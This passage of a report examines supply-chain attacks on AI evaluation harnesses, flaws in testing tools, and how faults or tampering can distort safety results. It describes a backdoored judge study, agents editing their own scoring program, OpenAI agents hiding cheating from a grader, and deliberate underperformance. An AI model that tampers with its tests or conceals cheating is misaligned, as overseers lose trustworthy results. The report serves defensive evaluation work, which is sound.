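Mercor gave more detail on June 25 in a letter to its experts, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). The malware gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to March 30, and the intruder downloaded data, including personal information. The letter describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy better. The intruder still had access six days after PyPI removed the malicious packages, which was possible because deleting a package doesn't cancel the credentials it has already stolen or remove a backdoor.

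Other claims about the breach are much less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records, and published samples. The Next Web reports the total as Mercor's own finding but attributes the detailed figures to court filings and the hackers. A lawsuit filed on April 1 alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. In its two statements, Mercor did not confirm the four-terabyte figure or say that the intruder had taken its customers' confidential methods.

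Meta nevertheless paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report cited by The Next Web. Meta had made no public statement by April 4. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not stopped its projects with Mercor. Meta's reported caution is understandable because Mercor works for several competing developers, so a single breach could reveal information about all of them.

The same risk applies to safety tests whose developers rely on outside contractors. An intruder who copied a contractor's private test questions could make them useless without touching the harness. No one has publicly confirmed that this happened at Mercor.

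### Guardrails AI and Mistral

A larger campaign followed in May. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, and two malicious versions on PyPI. The two on PyPI were version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI, a framework for validating AI models' output, and version 2.4.6 of the official package for using Mistral's models. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the Guardrails AI release to TeamPCP.

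Both Python packages ran the attackers' code when a program imported them, but only on Linux. The code downloaded a second program to steal credentials. SafeDep compared the malicious Guardrails AI release with the previous one and found that the attackers had added 15 lines to a single file, without trying to disguise them. Anyone who made the same comparison would have had a good chance of noticing the change.

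Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to a developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The malicious version of its Python package was available for about three hours on May 12. The attackers also published nine versions of Mistral's JavaScript packages, but these did not work because they referred to a missing file.

LiteLLM was not affected this time because, according to its security notice, it communicates with Mistral's service directly and does not use Mistral's package. This is a good argument for keeping a harness's dependency list short, since any installed package could carry malware.

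Some projects publish a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where, how and from what source they built a package. SafeDep found that the attackers had published both Python packages outside the projects' GitHub release processes, so neither package could have carried a genuine attestation from those processes. Anyone who expected an attestation could have taken its absence as a warning sign. The JavaScript packages reached npm by other routes, so this finding does not show whether any of them carried a valid attestation.

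### The second attack on LiteLLM

On October 21, LiteLLM published another malicious release, version 1.107.0. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to May 27, when somebody put a configuration file in a public repository without noticing that it contained the master key to one of the company's internal tools. The company quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed to be canceled, but never canceled it.

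An attacker used the key on October 10 and found a GitHub token with control over all of LiteLLM's repositories. That token led to two engineers' tokens and to several other internal systems, which the attacker searched mainly for keys to AI models.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it, and the attacker used one stolen identity for each step. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

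In March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process. In October, according to the company, LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a genuine signature from that system did not guarantee that a release was safe. The official Docker images, which the March attack had not affected, were also malicious in October.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they could use. Wiz says this fits a known type of crime in which thieves run AI services at the account owner's expense. The attempt is also the clearest evidence from these incidents that attackers can want access to models for its own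 sake, which makes a test machine with keys to many providers an appealing target. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to this release.

### Waiting before installing new releases

The malicious Python releases all disappeared from PyPI fairly quickly. The table shows the main differences between them.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Time on PyPI | How it got there |
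|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Uploaded outside the normal release process |
| Mistral 2.4.6 | May 12 | About 3 hours | Uploaded outside the normal release process |
| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | May 11 or 12 | Exact time unknown | Uploaded outside the normal release process |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 21 | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Published by LiteLLM's own release system |

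PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. A three-day wait would have protected a tester from every release in the table. It would have worked even for LiteLLM 1.107.0, because it doesn't depend on who signed the package.

The method relies on other people installing the package first and noticing something wrong. In March, they noticed largely because the malware had a bug, and better-made malware might go unnoticed for more than three days. A cooldown also delays legitimate fixes. Inspect's October 28 release, which stopped some log operations from importing files named in the log, would not have reached a tester with this setting until October 31. PyPI therefore advises users to pair a cooldown with a tool that watches for security updates, and some of these tools skip the wait for those updates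 by default.

PyPI also recommends lock files that record the hash of every package as well as its version. The common command `pip freeze` is not enough, because it records only names and versions. With a lock file that includes hashes, a tester gets the same packages on every installation until they update the file. However, if they created the file while a malicious release was available, it would pin that release.

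Copies of a package can survive after PyPI deletes it. Mistral advises users to check private mirrors, container images and package caches, the kind of storage that OpenAI's agents tampered with in July.

### Flaws in the testing tools themselves

Attackers had put data-stealing code in the compromised packages. A security flaw, by contrast, is a developer's mistake that an attacker might be able to exploit, and discovering one does not mean that anyone has exploited it. Three flaws published in 2026 affect tools made specifically for testing AI.

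Two flaws are in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning work in stages. Debian's *CVE-2026-31228* describes how the toolbox's robustness test for PyTorch models runs the text of two settings as Python code. Anyone who can choose those settings can therefore run any program. The risk is small for testers who write their own settings, but serious for a shared service that accepts them from other people.

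The other flaw is more relevant to safety testers, because an attacker could exploit it through the model under test. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), the toolbox loads a model's weights during a robustness evaluation without setting `weights_only=True`. A malicious pickle file could therefore run code before the evaluation measures anything.

This flaw endangers only people using PyTorch versions older than 2.6 if the toolbox leaves the option out. If the toolbox turns the restriction off, people using newer versions are also at risk unless they override that setting with PyTorch's environment variable.

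The third flaw is in the 0DIN AI Scanner, a web-based program from Mozilla's AI security team that uses garak to test models. Security Point Break's *Critical AI Red-Team Scanner Flaw Revives an Old Security Lesson* explains that any logged-in user could run commands on the server and steal its passwords and API keys. If several organizations share an installation, one organization might be able to read another's data. The flaw scores 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

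| Flaw | Affected versions | What an attacker needs | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31228 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox up to 1.20.1 | Control over two test settings | None in Debian's entry |
| CVE-2026-31229 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox up to 1.20.1 | Control over the model file, or over which file the test loads | None in NVD's entry |
| CVE-2026-41512 | 0DIN AI Scanner 1.0.0 to 1.4.0 | An account on the scanner | One unsourced statement |

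Security Point Break says there are reports that attackers have exploited the 0DIN flaw, but it names no victim and does not say who made the reports, so this is weak evidence of an actual attack. The flaw is serious either way, because a testing team may give accounts to many people who should not be able to read its keys. Version 1.4.1 fixes the flaw. Testers who run garak by itself are not affected, because the flaw was in the software that Mozilla's team built around it.

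## How a compromised harness could hide or invent findings

An attacker who controls a harness can steal keys and can also change the number that the tester publishes, because the harness produces it. The harness formats each prompt, sets how the model generates its answer, records the answer, gets a judge's verdict, combines the verdicts into a rate and writes a log. A fault at any of these stages can change the result even if the others work.

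There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately falsifying a safety finding through a compromised harness. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, since a successful falsification would look like an ordinary result. The nearest known incident was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents swapped a benchmark's software image and sometimes tried to hide cheating from a grader. The swap is not known to have changed a score. Most other evidence comes from honest mistakes and laboratory experiments, which at least show how large such errors can be.

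### The arithmetic of a wrong verdict

Suppose again that a model gives 60 harmful answers to 400 prompts, a true rate of 15%. The rate that the harness reports depends on how many of the 60 the judge catches and how many of the 340 harmless answers it flags by mistake:

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm share

| Judge | Harmful answers caught (of 60) | Harmless answers flagged (of 340) | Reported rate |
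|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 60 | 0 | 15% |
| Misses half of the harmful answers | 30 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Flags 5% of the harmless answers | 60 | 17 | 19.25% |
| Makes 17 mistakes of each kind | 43 | 17 | 15% |

The judge in the last row gets 34 answers wrong and still reports the correct rate, so a plausible rate is no evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

False alarms matter most when a model is fairly safe. If only 4 of the 400 answers (1%) were harmful, a judge that caught all four but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would report a rate of almost 6%. Missing two of the four harmful answers would lower the reported rate by only half a percentage point.

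A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the measured rate. The true rate is (measured rate − false-alarm share) / (share caught − false-alarm share). In the third row, that is (19.25 − 5) / (100 − 5), or 15%. But a judge's error rates vary with the model under test and the type of attack, so figures from one test may not apply to another.

### Prompts and generation settings

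The best-known dispute over a harness concerned MMLU, a test of general knowledge rather than safety. In 2023 Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used LM Evaluation Harness, gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores than Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company then ran MMLU on the same models using LM Evaluation Harness, the original code from MMLU's creators, and HELM, a test suite from Stanford.

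| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code but 3.9 points lower with LM Evaluation Harness. Adding a constant to every score could not have corrected the difference, because the harness raised the score of the weakest model in the table and lowered the scores of the others.

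The prompts differed slightly. LM Evaluation Harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The programs also scored the answers differently. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM gave credit only if the model's most likely output was the correct letter, and LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. Because both the wording and the scoring changed, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

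Two versions of the same program can also give different scores. A user in the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* blamed a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, and reported that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. The harness's developers eventually changed its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face had to rerun every model. A year later, Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still publishing MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. Harness bugs also still occur. An October 2026 fix to Inspect corrected two scorers that gave undeserved perfect scores.

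In red-teaming, the closest evidence on prompt formatting comes from Fogel and colleagues, who found that a safety-oriented template and system prompt made models refuse more often.

The published examples for generation settings also come from tests of ability. A harness needs a rule for when an answer has ended. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the rule for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was to stop at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. A model that began with "Here is the solution:" would have been cut off before it gave the solution.

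The numerical precision of the weights can matter too. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested one Llama model on 500 MMLU questions. It scored 58.9% at 16-bit precision on a GPU and 51.4% in a 4-bit version with a different context size. Three runs of the 4-bit version on different machines scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%, a spread the researchers attributed to random sampling of the answers. A tester who sees a score move by 4 points on a test of this size therefore can't assume that anything has changed.

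A harness that cuts answers short or confuses the model with an unfamiliar format would hide a finding in a test of dangerous skills, even if no one intended it to.

### The recorded answer

A harness can mark a correct answer as wrong. SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, passed on a report that the Open LLM Leaderboard had counted the model's correct mathematics answers as invalid. Hugging Face replied that the model, like Llama 3.1, did not follow the format of the examples in the prompt. In February 2025, the company announced that it had used a better answer checker to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard (Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025)).

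Safety tests involve similar choices. *SafeStart* (2026) studies whether models become less safe when an operator speeds them up by using fewer of their "experts", the specialized parts of some networks. The researchers showed one judge only the first 1,024 tokens (units of text) of each answer and another only the first 512, so harmful material after the cutoff could not affect that judge's verdict. If the program could not read a verdict, they counted it as safe.

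That default hardly mattered in this study. Of 213,816 verdicts from the first judge, Llama Guard 3, only one was unreadable. It was a stray letter followed by "unsafe", which the program recorded as a pass. The researchers state these rules, so readers can check how much they could have affected the result.

Missing answers were more common. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS gave no final answer in 3 of 1,416 cases with four experts active, and in 162 (11.4%) with two. If a harness scores a blank as safe, a malfunctioning model looks more cautious. None of these examples shows a recording fault reversing a published safety finding, but they do show why reports should state their rules for blank and unreadable answers next to the rate.

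### How far an honest judge can move the rate

The most direct evidence from safety tests concerns the judge stage. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, then graded the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm but differed in wording, in whether the judge had an expert persona and in whether it had to assess each claim separately.

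| Model under test | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their type, which moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points. The judge was apparently stricter when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" rather than a "senior AI safety evaluator", although other words also changed.

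DeepSeek V3 was almost always the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest, so large differences between models persisted. The order of the models in between was much less stable. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, GLM-5 was safer than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under at least one set of instructions and less safe under at least one other in 83.6% of the samples.

The overall range overstates the problem for the most dangerous subjects. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, probably because people disagree about what counts as harm there. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which is still large compared with an average rate of 5.5%. A team that reports only one number for the whole benchmark would not see the difference.

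Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment can't establish which instructions were right. But it shows how little someone would need to change to alter a result.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges against reference labels on 37,660 answers to Chinese-language prompts. On disguised prompts, no judge both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. For two of the 21 kinds of disguise, all seven judges caught a smaller share of unsafe answers, so adding a second judge would not necessarily have caught what the first one missed. The reference labels came mostly from agreement among models, with experts checking samples, so they may have some of the same blind spots as the judges.

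*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) relies on human labels instead. The researchers ran attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful. People labelled 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the judge's flags were correct. The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. One was right 45% of the time for one combination of model and prompts, and 58% for another.

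These judges had done well in their developers' own tests, but those tests did not include the strange text that attacks often produce. Agreement among judges did not guarantee accuracy either, since on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. The study provides much less evidence about missed harm, because people labeled only answers that the first judge had flagged. Reading thousands of apparent refusals would have used up the budget.

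### A judge that someone has tampered with

An attacker could also train a hidden rule into a judge model. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built judges with a backdoor that reacts to a trigger in the text being graded. The attack works only if the model under test produces the trigger, so the attacker needs influence over both models. A developer who submits a model for testing and also supplies a popular open judge would have that influence.

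An attacker who had full control over the judge's training data and poisoned 10% of it raised the average score of the attacker's model from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Poisoning just 1% raised it from 1.4 to 4.6. The effect was much smaller, and did not appear with every kind of trigger, when the attacker could only place material on websites, where the judge's developer might later collect it.

The result for a guard model, which sorts text into safe and unsafe, is closer to a safety test. The model passed 45.03% of unsafe items containing the trigger before the poisoning and 82.87% afterwards. (The paper's abstract gives 89%, but its results table gives 82.87%.) Accuracy on ordinary items was 92.72% before and 92.74% after, so a tester who checked the model on ordinary items would have found nothing wrong.

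If all 60 harmful answers carried the trigger and the judge raised no false alarms, the formula gives a reported rate of 8.2% with the clean guard and 2.6% with the poisoned one. This is only an illustration, because the experiment graded prompts instead of answers. It also used a small guard that missed nearly half of the unsafe items even before it was poisoned.

The same method can also lower a competitor's scores. In one setting, poisoned judges gave a competitor's model the lowest score up to 100% of the time, compared with about 69% for the clean judge. This attack requires the competitor to have built on weights the attacker supplied. Tong and colleagues demonstrated all of this in the laboratory and do not report finding a poisoned judge in use. In their main test, averaging the weights of two poisoned judges removed the backdoor.

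### From verdicts to a published rate

Red-teamers often try the same request many times and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Each extra attempt makes a false success more likely. If a model gives 100 harmless answers and the judge wrongly flags 1% of such answers at random, the chance of wrongly counting the attack as successful is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

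*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in an attack called Best-of-N, which made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. When the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's flags that people had confirmed, Best-of-N fell to last place, because most of its apparent successes were the judge's mistakes. None of these attacks was designed to fool a judge, so an honest researcher could have published the inflated figure.

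A scoring rule can also give credit for the wrong thing. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) compared pairs of agent runs that finished with the same progress, except that one run in each pair could make further progress and then undo it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rule based on the highest progress reached scored those runs 0.252 higher on average, while two judge models scored them only about 0.02 higher. A rule based only on the final state made no such errors.

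Testers must also decide how to count verdicts that the program cannot read. Zhang left these out, and they made up 4.6% of the total. In a test with 400 prompts, that would be about 18. If the judge marked 60 of the other responses as harmful, the harmful rate would be 15.7% with the unreadable verdicts left out, 15% if they count as safe and 19.5% if they count as harmful. None of these choices is dishonest, but two teams that choose differently will appear to disagree about the model.

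Readers can't always reconstruct how a harness's results became a published score. *MMLU reproducibility issue* (ykoreeda, August 2023) reported that averaging the harness's results by subject did not give the MMLU figure published on the leaderboard. Hugging Face confirmed that it processed the results further with its own code. There was no sign of manipulation, but someone with access only to the harness could not have ruled it out.

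### Missing logs

No published case seems to show an altered log changing a safety finding. Missing records are a better-documented problem. Yang and colleagues audited nine test setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2026. For four of them, they could not determine whether answers had actually leaked, partly because records of the runs were unavailable.

Even good records need interpretation. Two of the auditors examined the same evidence independently, and at first they agreed on whether a leak had occurred, and by which route, in only four of the nine setups. They later settled every disagreement. The low initial agreement suggests that a second reader should check any claim that a log shows no leak in a test.

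The audit also describes a scorer that could have hidden a finding. Yang and colleagues wrote a program to detect when a model had reproduced a benchmark's official solution, and it flagged 3 of 168 outputs. Human reviewers had identified five reproductions, two in one model's answers and three in the other's, and the program caught only one of them, in the second model's answers. The researchers called this a failure of measurement and drew no conclusion about copying. Without the human check, the low count could have been taken as evidence that copying was rare.

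### When an agent can edit its own test

Many agent tests put the scoring program in the same folder as the agent's work. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) tested agents that could edit this program. The agent had to improve a machine-learning model for credit risk, image recognition or the classification of film reviews. It could raise its score by building a better model, changing the scoring program, or training on the held-out test data.

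The researchers first used a script to attempt both kinds of cheating under four levels of protection, with 120 runs per level for each of two language models. They then removed the script and asked agents only to improve the score.

| Protection | Scripted changes to the scorer succeeded | Scripted use of test data succeeded | Unscripted runs with a false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
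| A clean outside copy computes the score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Locking either the test data or the scorer protected that one and left the other fully exposed. The unscripted agents never tried to use the test data, but they tried to change the scorer in half of the runs. Locking the scorer made their runs about 25% to 31% longer. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full protection added only about 2% to the run length.

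The detector produced no false positives. In 11 of 240 unprotected control runs, the reported and true scores differed for no identified reason, and the researchers classed these runs as inconclusive. In real investigations too, a mismatch between two scores is a reason to look further but does not prove tampering.

The 50% figure combines two agent designs in equal numbers, so one may have tampered far more than the other. The definition of tampering covers any proposed change to the scoring program, whatever the agent was trying to do. The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so they are poor guides to how often a current agent would tamper. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July, however, leaves little doubt that current agents can.

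The experiment has a more basic limit for supply-chain security. Keeping a trusted copy of the scorer outside the test protects the score if an agent edits the scorer during the test, but not if the tester downloaded an altered scorer, because then the trusted copy is also wrong.

### Who would gain, and who would get caught

The developer of the tested model has the clearest reason to want a finding hidden, especially if a bad result would delay a release or require expensive safeguards. An outside tester who depends on that developer for further work has a similar but weaker motive. Schnabl and colleagues note that conflicting incentives can produce audits that do not serve the public, and that a model may itself underperform on purpose.

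Invented findings would benefit a rival, or a researcher or company promoting a new attack or a product that defends against it. They could also help someone who wants a regulator to act. These motives are plausible, but the known errors, both missed and false findings, have innocent explanations.

An invented finding is more likely to be caught than a hidden one, because it attributes specific answers to a specific model, and the model's developer has the skill and a strong reason to check them. In the example with 17 false alarms, a reader could find them all by examining only the 77 flagged answers. A false finding can still do damage before it is corrected, and checking is harder if the tester withholds the answers as too dangerous to publish.

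A hidden finding gives nobody a particular answer to dispute. If the judge misses 30 of the 60 harmful answers, those 30 are among the 370 it marked as safe, which people seldom read. Even *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for flagged answers. Leaderboard users complained that the scores for LLaMA and Qwen were too low, and their complaints led to the discovery of faults, but a developer whose model receives a flattering safety result has no such reason to complain.

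Accidental faults also tend to hide findings. Truncated answers, unfamiliar formats and blank replies mostly make a model look less capable or less harmful, while judges that flag too readily and loose scoring rules have the opposite effect. Someone who wanted to hide a result could therefore plant a fault that looks just like a common bug.

Reading a sample of the "safe" answers would correct some of this imbalance. If 30 of the 370 are harmful, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of including at least one. But this works only if the harness recorded what the model wrote. If the fault is in the prompt or the generation settings, the logged answers may be harmless, and only another run with a different setup could reveal the problem.

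## Checking that a test ran what it says it ran

A published attack success rate depends on the weights of the model and the judge, the prompts, and the exact versions of dozens of software packages. Testers can use several controls to lock these files in advance or to show outsiders afterwards which ones they used, but none of the controls can show that the files were good to begin with. The simplest control takes one extra line of code, and the most demanding requires special hardware.

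### Pinning to a commit or hash

Only a commit identifier or a hash specifies the exact files. Git, the version-tracking system behind the Hub, also has tags that usually mark releases, but these are unreliable because owners can move or delete them (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*).

Pinning proves that two runs used the same file, but not who wrote it or what it does. Anyone can put another person's name on a Git commit, and most commits carry no signature to confirm the name. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. A pinned commit can also contain malware. In May 2026, malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, fetched a component containing the attackers' code from an exact commit in TanStack's own GitHub repository, according to SafeDep.

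Although pinning costs almost nothing, many people skip it, as the LiteLLM downloads in March showed.

Many judges are commercial models that run on somebody else's servers, so a tester can't pin them. A dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` is not enough to show that a judge stayed the same. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, 69,600 times in all, and recorded a code that OpenAI returned to identify its server configuration. Every name produced many codes. The steadiest, a dated version, produced 37, and the most common of these appeared in 18.8% of its responses. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so a new code could mean different hardware rather than a different model, and a matching code doesn't prove it is the same model.

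### Running artifacts without keys or a network

A tester can download an untrusted model's files, cut the network connection, and then load the model in a container or virtual machine that holds no credentials. If the files are malicious, there are no keys to steal and no connection for sending anything out.

A commercial judge complicates this because it needs a key and a connection. One solution is to split the test. The isolated machine generates the answers and saves them as plain text, and a second machine, which never loads the untrusted model, sends them to the judge.

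Isolation has to last for the whole run. The malicious Guardrails AI and Mistral Python packages ran their code on import, so SafeDep warns that a sandbox around the installation step alone would not have caught them. Any service the isolated machine can still reach is also a possible way out, as a package cache was in OpenAI's July test.

Isolation does not protect the test's result, and there seems to be no published count of how many testing teams use it.

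### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. When LiteLLM published its malicious release in October, a team with an up-to-date list could have quickly checked whether any of its harnesses included that version.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have extended the idea to AI. Their guidance covers the origin of models and the datasets used to train or validate them, as well as ordinary software, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The guidance expressly creates no legal requirement. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises organizations to require such lists and keep them.

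A bill of materials is only as reliable as the information its author put in. It can't show whether a listed component is malicious, and without hashes it would look the same after somebody replaced a file. It is unclear how many developers of models or harnesses publish a bill of materials.

### Signing models

A signature ties a set of files to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has developed a format for models in which one signature covers a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes. According to OpenSSF (2025), the signature is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate for an online account and records the signing in a public log.

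Checking a signature shows that a known identity signed the model and that nobody has altered it since, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The person checking has to know whose signature to expect, because otherwise a model with a stranger's valid signature would pass. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the example command for verifying a model includes the signer's claimed identity.

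Adoption of model signing varies greatly between hubs. Nvidia signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalog. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google and OpenSSF tried automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Users uploaded models as usual, and Kaggle signed each one with the uploader's identity. This is convenient, but it ties the signature to the account, so anyone who took over the account could presumably get a valid signature for a different model.

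The available figures for the Hugging Face Hub are old and cover signed commits, not the newer format. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's display of whether a signature was valid.

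A signature on a developer's weights also does not cover the quantized copies that many people run. A volunteer's signature on a GGUF file proves only who published it, not that it is a faithful copy of the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could check this by re-creating the file byte for byte. Of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub in August 2026, they excluded two that had no weights and found that none of the other 198 recorded enough information to re-create the files.

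No GGUF file could have met the full standard on its own, because the format has no field for the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor and settings used in the conversion. When the researchers ignored the build environment, 148 of the 198 passed. They also tried to re-create eight quantized files from four repositories. The published information was not enough for the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision of each tensor, seven of the eight files matched the originals exactly on one type of processor and five on another. Better record-keeping would therefore solve much of the problem.

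### Provenance attestations and hijacked builds

Provenance attestations help against an attacker who uses a stolen password to upload a package, because that package did not come from the project's usual build process.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found attestations for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. On PyPI, which matters more for test harnesses, about 40% of sampled packages had an attestation on at least one release. All these samples include only packages that publish releases regularly, so the share among all packages is probably lower.

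In the May 2026 campaign, attackers got their code into TanStack's release process through a shared cache, stole the temporary credential that the process used for signing, and published 84 malicious package versions. The attestations were valid and named the correct repository and process, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) from SLSA, a framework that sorts build systems into security levels. In October, LiteLLM's own release system also signed a malicious version.

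A valid attestation is therefore evidence of where a package came from, but it does not show that the developers intended its contents. Checking for the expected repository and build process would not have helped TanStack's users, since both were correct.

SLSA argues that a build system at its third level would have prevented the attack. Npm's built-in attestations reach the second level, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. The third also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing key. The argument is convincing for this attack, which depended on the lack of both protections. But even a third-level system would build and attest malicious source code. SLSA also recommends watching for unusual events. Both TanStack runs that published malware failed, so an alert on packages published by failed runs could have exposed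 the attack within minutes.

The JavaScript package manager pnpm has an optional setting that automatically refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one, such as a release missing its attestation. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials, and it flagged malicious releases in five. It missed the March attack on LiteLLM because the project had not published attestations before then. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the same 12 attacks. A testing team with time for only one of these measures should therefore choose the wait.

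### Re-running a test from its logs

An outsider can check a test's result instead of its files, either by grading the logged answers again or by re-running the whole test. Regrading is cheaper and does not require access to the tested model. A full re-run sends the prompts to the model again, so it can also reveal problems with the model's settings or with how its answers were recorded.

Checking that a test ran as reported is hard in practice. *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024) says that the developers of LM Evaluation Harness built it because they often struggled to reproduce published results. Testers may also withhold logs that contain dangerous answers.

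Even an honest re-run rarely gives identical answers. Outputs can vary at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that an exact repetition would require a record of the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator, as well as the same numerical software, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals.

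Chance variation limits what a full re-run can detect. If a model's true attack success rate is 15%, two unaltered runs of 400 prompts could differ by up to about 5 percentage points by chance, using the usual 95% range. A re-run might therefore fail to reveal that somebody had lowered the published rate from 15% to 12%. Regrading avoids this variation because it uses the same answers.

### Attestable Audits

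Schnabl and colleagues designed a test that an outsider can verify without seeing the model or the prompts. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a region of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. The hardware can produce a signed report containing a hash of the software that started there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the outsider supplies a fresh random value for each request so that nobody can reuse an old report.

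The audit works as follows.

1. The protected environment starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a report that covers the image and the key.
2. The model's developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the image's hash with one they trust.
3. The developer encrypts the weights for the environment, and the auditor does the same with the test code and prompts. Neither can read the other's files.
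4. The environment decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test in a sandbox.
5. It publishes a single overall result and an attestation that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. Both go into a public log.

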